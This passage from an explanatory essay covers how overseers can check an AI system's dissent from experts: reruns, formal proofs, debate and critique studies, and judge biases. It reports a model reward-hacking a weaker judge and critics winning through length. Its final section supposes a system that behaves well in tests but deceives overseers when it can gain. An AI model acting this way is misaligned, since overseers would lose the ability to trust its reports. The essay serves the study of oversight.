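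An independent expert should know neither answer, and preferably should not know that the case is in dispute. The overseer can hide the dispute by putting the case in a batch of routine ones. Experts who see an AI's answer can easily let a mistake pass. In *EduPanel* (2026), a test of an AI panel that rates teaching videos, experts reviewed outputs, some with errors the researchers had planted. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. They often recognised an error but left their own rating unchanged.

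The overseer can rerun the model after correcting a suspicious input, such as a blood test in the wrong unit, or change one input at a time to see which one the dissent depends on. If the dissent disappears when the overseer removes an old scan, the overseer can then examine that scan. A dissent that persists through every rerun may still be wrong. For example, a model that rates asthmatics as low risk will keep doing so even when the input data are correct.

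A system's explanation can show the overseer what to check, even though it is weak evidence that the system is right. Highlighting what an AI had relied on did little to help clinicians spot its bias. But Gemini 3's forecast about the oil reserve rested on the timing of a weekly count, which anyone could look up. An overseer who has checked a fact like this can base the decision on it and disregard the system's explanation.

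Starting with a cheap check is often worthwhile. Suppose a rerun costs 0.1, exposes half of the wrong dissents and never rules out a correct one. A dissent that survives the rerun is 11% likely to be right. If the conclusive test costs 8, testing every dissent loses an average of 2 per dissent. Testing only those that survive the rerun gains about 1.7, because the overseer runs only slightly more than half as many conclusive tests.

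### Two refuted beliefs in mathematics

Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. If many experts believe that 8,051 is prime and a system answers "83 × 97", one multiplication shows that the system is right, regardless of its past record or how many experts disagree. In autumn 2026, AI systems overturned two much more serious expert beliefs in a similar way.

One concerned matrix multiplication, which combines two square tables of numbers into a third. If the tables have *n* rows and columns, the schoolbook method takes about *n*³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs about *n*^2.81, and by 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. Many of them expected the true limit to be 2, since any method must write down *n*² results. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the limit is 9/4 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication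 Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). For tables with a million rows, *n*^2.25 is about 32 times as large as *n*².

A reader can check the result without following all 111 pages of the paper, because OpenAI also wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which software can verify every logical step. The reader still has to make sure that the formal statement means what it should, but Maier found the file containing it short and readable. The one difference he noticed is that the formal version, unlike the paper, doesn't allow division. This hardly matters for the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that removing divisions leaves it unchanged over infinite number systems. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes how the audit site rebuilt the proof and ran it successfully through two separate checking programs.

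The proof belongs to a large collection of AI-generated mathematics. OpenAI withdrew three papers from the collection in October after a sign error was found, and none of the three had a formal version. An overseer who relied on the collection's record would have trusted those papers and the matrix result equally, but the formal check distinguishes them.

The other belief concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps for *n* numbers, and computer scientists widely believed that no method could lower the exponent. They believed the same about the *n*³ steps needed to find the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. The Computational Complexity blog post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces notes written two years earlier on why people held these beliefs. The main reason was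 that many people had tried and failed to find faster methods. Those failures are evidence, but weaker evidence than they seem if everyone tried similar ideas.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes both beliefs with methods that take about *n*^1.9992 and *n*^2.9995 steps. Ignoring constant factors, the first method saves less than 2% of the steps even for a billion numbers. But the experts had believed that no lower exponent was possible, so even a reduction this small proves them wrong.

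Anthropic's Claude found the key algorithm without human input during a session on a cryptography problem. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with different algebraic identities, without success. Anthropic showed them the algorithm, and they simplified and strengthened it. Claude later formalized the main results in Lean. Lean rejects a faulty step no matter who wrote it, so it doesn't matter that the same developer's AI produced both the algorithm and the formal proof.

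The system's record hardly matters here, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that record leads an overseer to give a dissent a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, and the checking software would pass a false proof one time in a million. If the proof passes, the dissent is about 99.9% likely to be right. If the overseer had started at 1 in 10, the probability would be over 99.99%, and the difference is unlikely to change any practical decision.

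### When the overseer can't judge the answer

Few dissents come with a proof. No formal argument can show, for example, that a shadow on a mammogram is a tumour. Sometimes the overseer also has no practical way to measure the answer and lacks the knowledge to assess the system's reasoning. For such cases, researchers have proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner. They hope that exposing a false argument is easier than defending one.

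Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate helps people judge unfamiliar topics in science and technology. About half of the human judges started with a false general belief about their topic. Reading a debate raised the share who chose the correct statement out of two from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for an answer chosen without regard to the truth, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance.

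Debate clearly helped, but 57.6% is not far above a coin toss. Judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 after reading a debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total.

AI judges benefited less consistently from debate. With no beliefs planted in advance, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Google's small Gemma model fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. An overseer who delegates the judging to a weaker AI could therefore get worse judgments than without a debate.

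Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, ran a similar comparison using factual claims about COVID-19. Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, whereas a single adviser left it almost unchanged, moving it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among judges who broadly accepted the scientific consensus, a lone adviser that contradicted the judge's first answer persuaded 77.5% of them when it was right and 60.5% when it was wrong, so being persuaded was only weak evidence that the adviser was right.

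Being persuaded is therefore a very poor test of whether a dissent is right. If the dissent in the worked example persuaded the overseer at those rates, its chance of being right would rise only from 6% to 7.6%, still too low to act on. After a debate, about 43% of the judges in the same group who started out wrong changed their minds, compared with about 13% of those who started out right. At those rates, a change of mind would raise the dissent's chance of being right from 6% to 17%, enough to justify acting in that example. The judges were members of the public and the AI was GPT-4o, an older model, so the rates could be quite different for an expert facing a current system.

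### Critics worth hearing

An overseer may be able to check a dissent with a single critique rather than a full debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one AI solve programming and logic problems, a second copy criticise or endorse the solution, and a weaker AI judge whether it was correct. In three of five pairs of models, the judge did better with the critic than when it heard only the solver's defence. In those three, it accepted wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Almost all of the benefit came from the first critique, before any rebuttals.

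In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also did less checking of their own once they had a critique, and treated its objection as evidence in itself. An overseer who asks for a critique should therefore look for a specific claim that can be checked, such as an input that makes a program fail. As with any second model, the critique adds little if both systems make the same error.

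### When the false case wins

Rhetorical tricks can also sway judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to read AI debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to early information. These tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The researchers had kept only tricks that changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so ordinary arguments may mislead people less.

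Training can make this worse. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using the approval of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. After a while the judge's approval kept rising as the solutions became less accurate, because the model was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. When the researchers added a critic rewarded for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

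In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time because the judge favoured length, so its wins gave an overseer little information. Limiting criticisms to 150 words fixed this but left less room for valid objections that need a long explanation.

A system's good average record also affects the people judging its answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested people who knew that a model was usually but not always right. None of the simple methods they tried improved accuracy overall. But in one of their two studies, showing people arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong. The case for the consensus is therefore worth hearing even when the system has a good record.

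Panel discussion can also lead a member who is right to give up the correct answer. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges, some with true beliefs and some with false ones, discuss each debate. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time but a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Forcing panels of three copies to agree made them less accurate. An overseer who consults several judges should collect their answers separately before any discussion.

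### A system that isn't trying to be accurate

So far we have assumed that a wrong dissent is an honest mistake or, at worst, the result of somebody misleading the system. But training might produce a system with aims of its own, which answers accurately in tests but misleads people when it could gain something. Its record would be weak evidence of its reliability in the cases that matter most.

Training can unintentionally steer a system away from accuracy, as happened when Kenton and colleagues rewarded a model for a judge's approval. That model's mistakes showed up on problems with known answers, but a system that behaved well only in tests would be harder to catch. If a newer version misbehaves less in tests, it may be better behaved or just better at recognising tests, and test results alone can't establish which.

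Even a small chance that a system behaves well only in tests can matter for a rare dissent. Suppose an honest system sharply dissents in 1% of cases and is right in 30% of those. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance that the system is of another kind, which behaves identically in tests but gives a false sharp dissent in 20% of high-stakes cases. If it now dissents in such a case, the chance that it is the misleading kind is

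(0.02 × 0.2)/(0.02 × 0.2 + 0.98 × 0.01)

or 29%, and the chance that the dissent is right falls from 30% to 21%. Another thousand good test results wouldn't lower the 2%, because both kinds of system would produce them.

Some checks still work on a system that may be trying to deceive its overseer. The validity of a proof doesn't depend on the aims of the system that wrote it, and neither does whether a borehole finds water. Rerunning the system or asking it to explain itself is less useful, because it could repeat the misleading answer and its explanation could be part of the deception. The overseer should also decide what to measure and who measures it, since the system could pick a test that would come out in its favour. If the system supplies a program as evidence, someone should run it on an isolated computer, where it can't do any damage.
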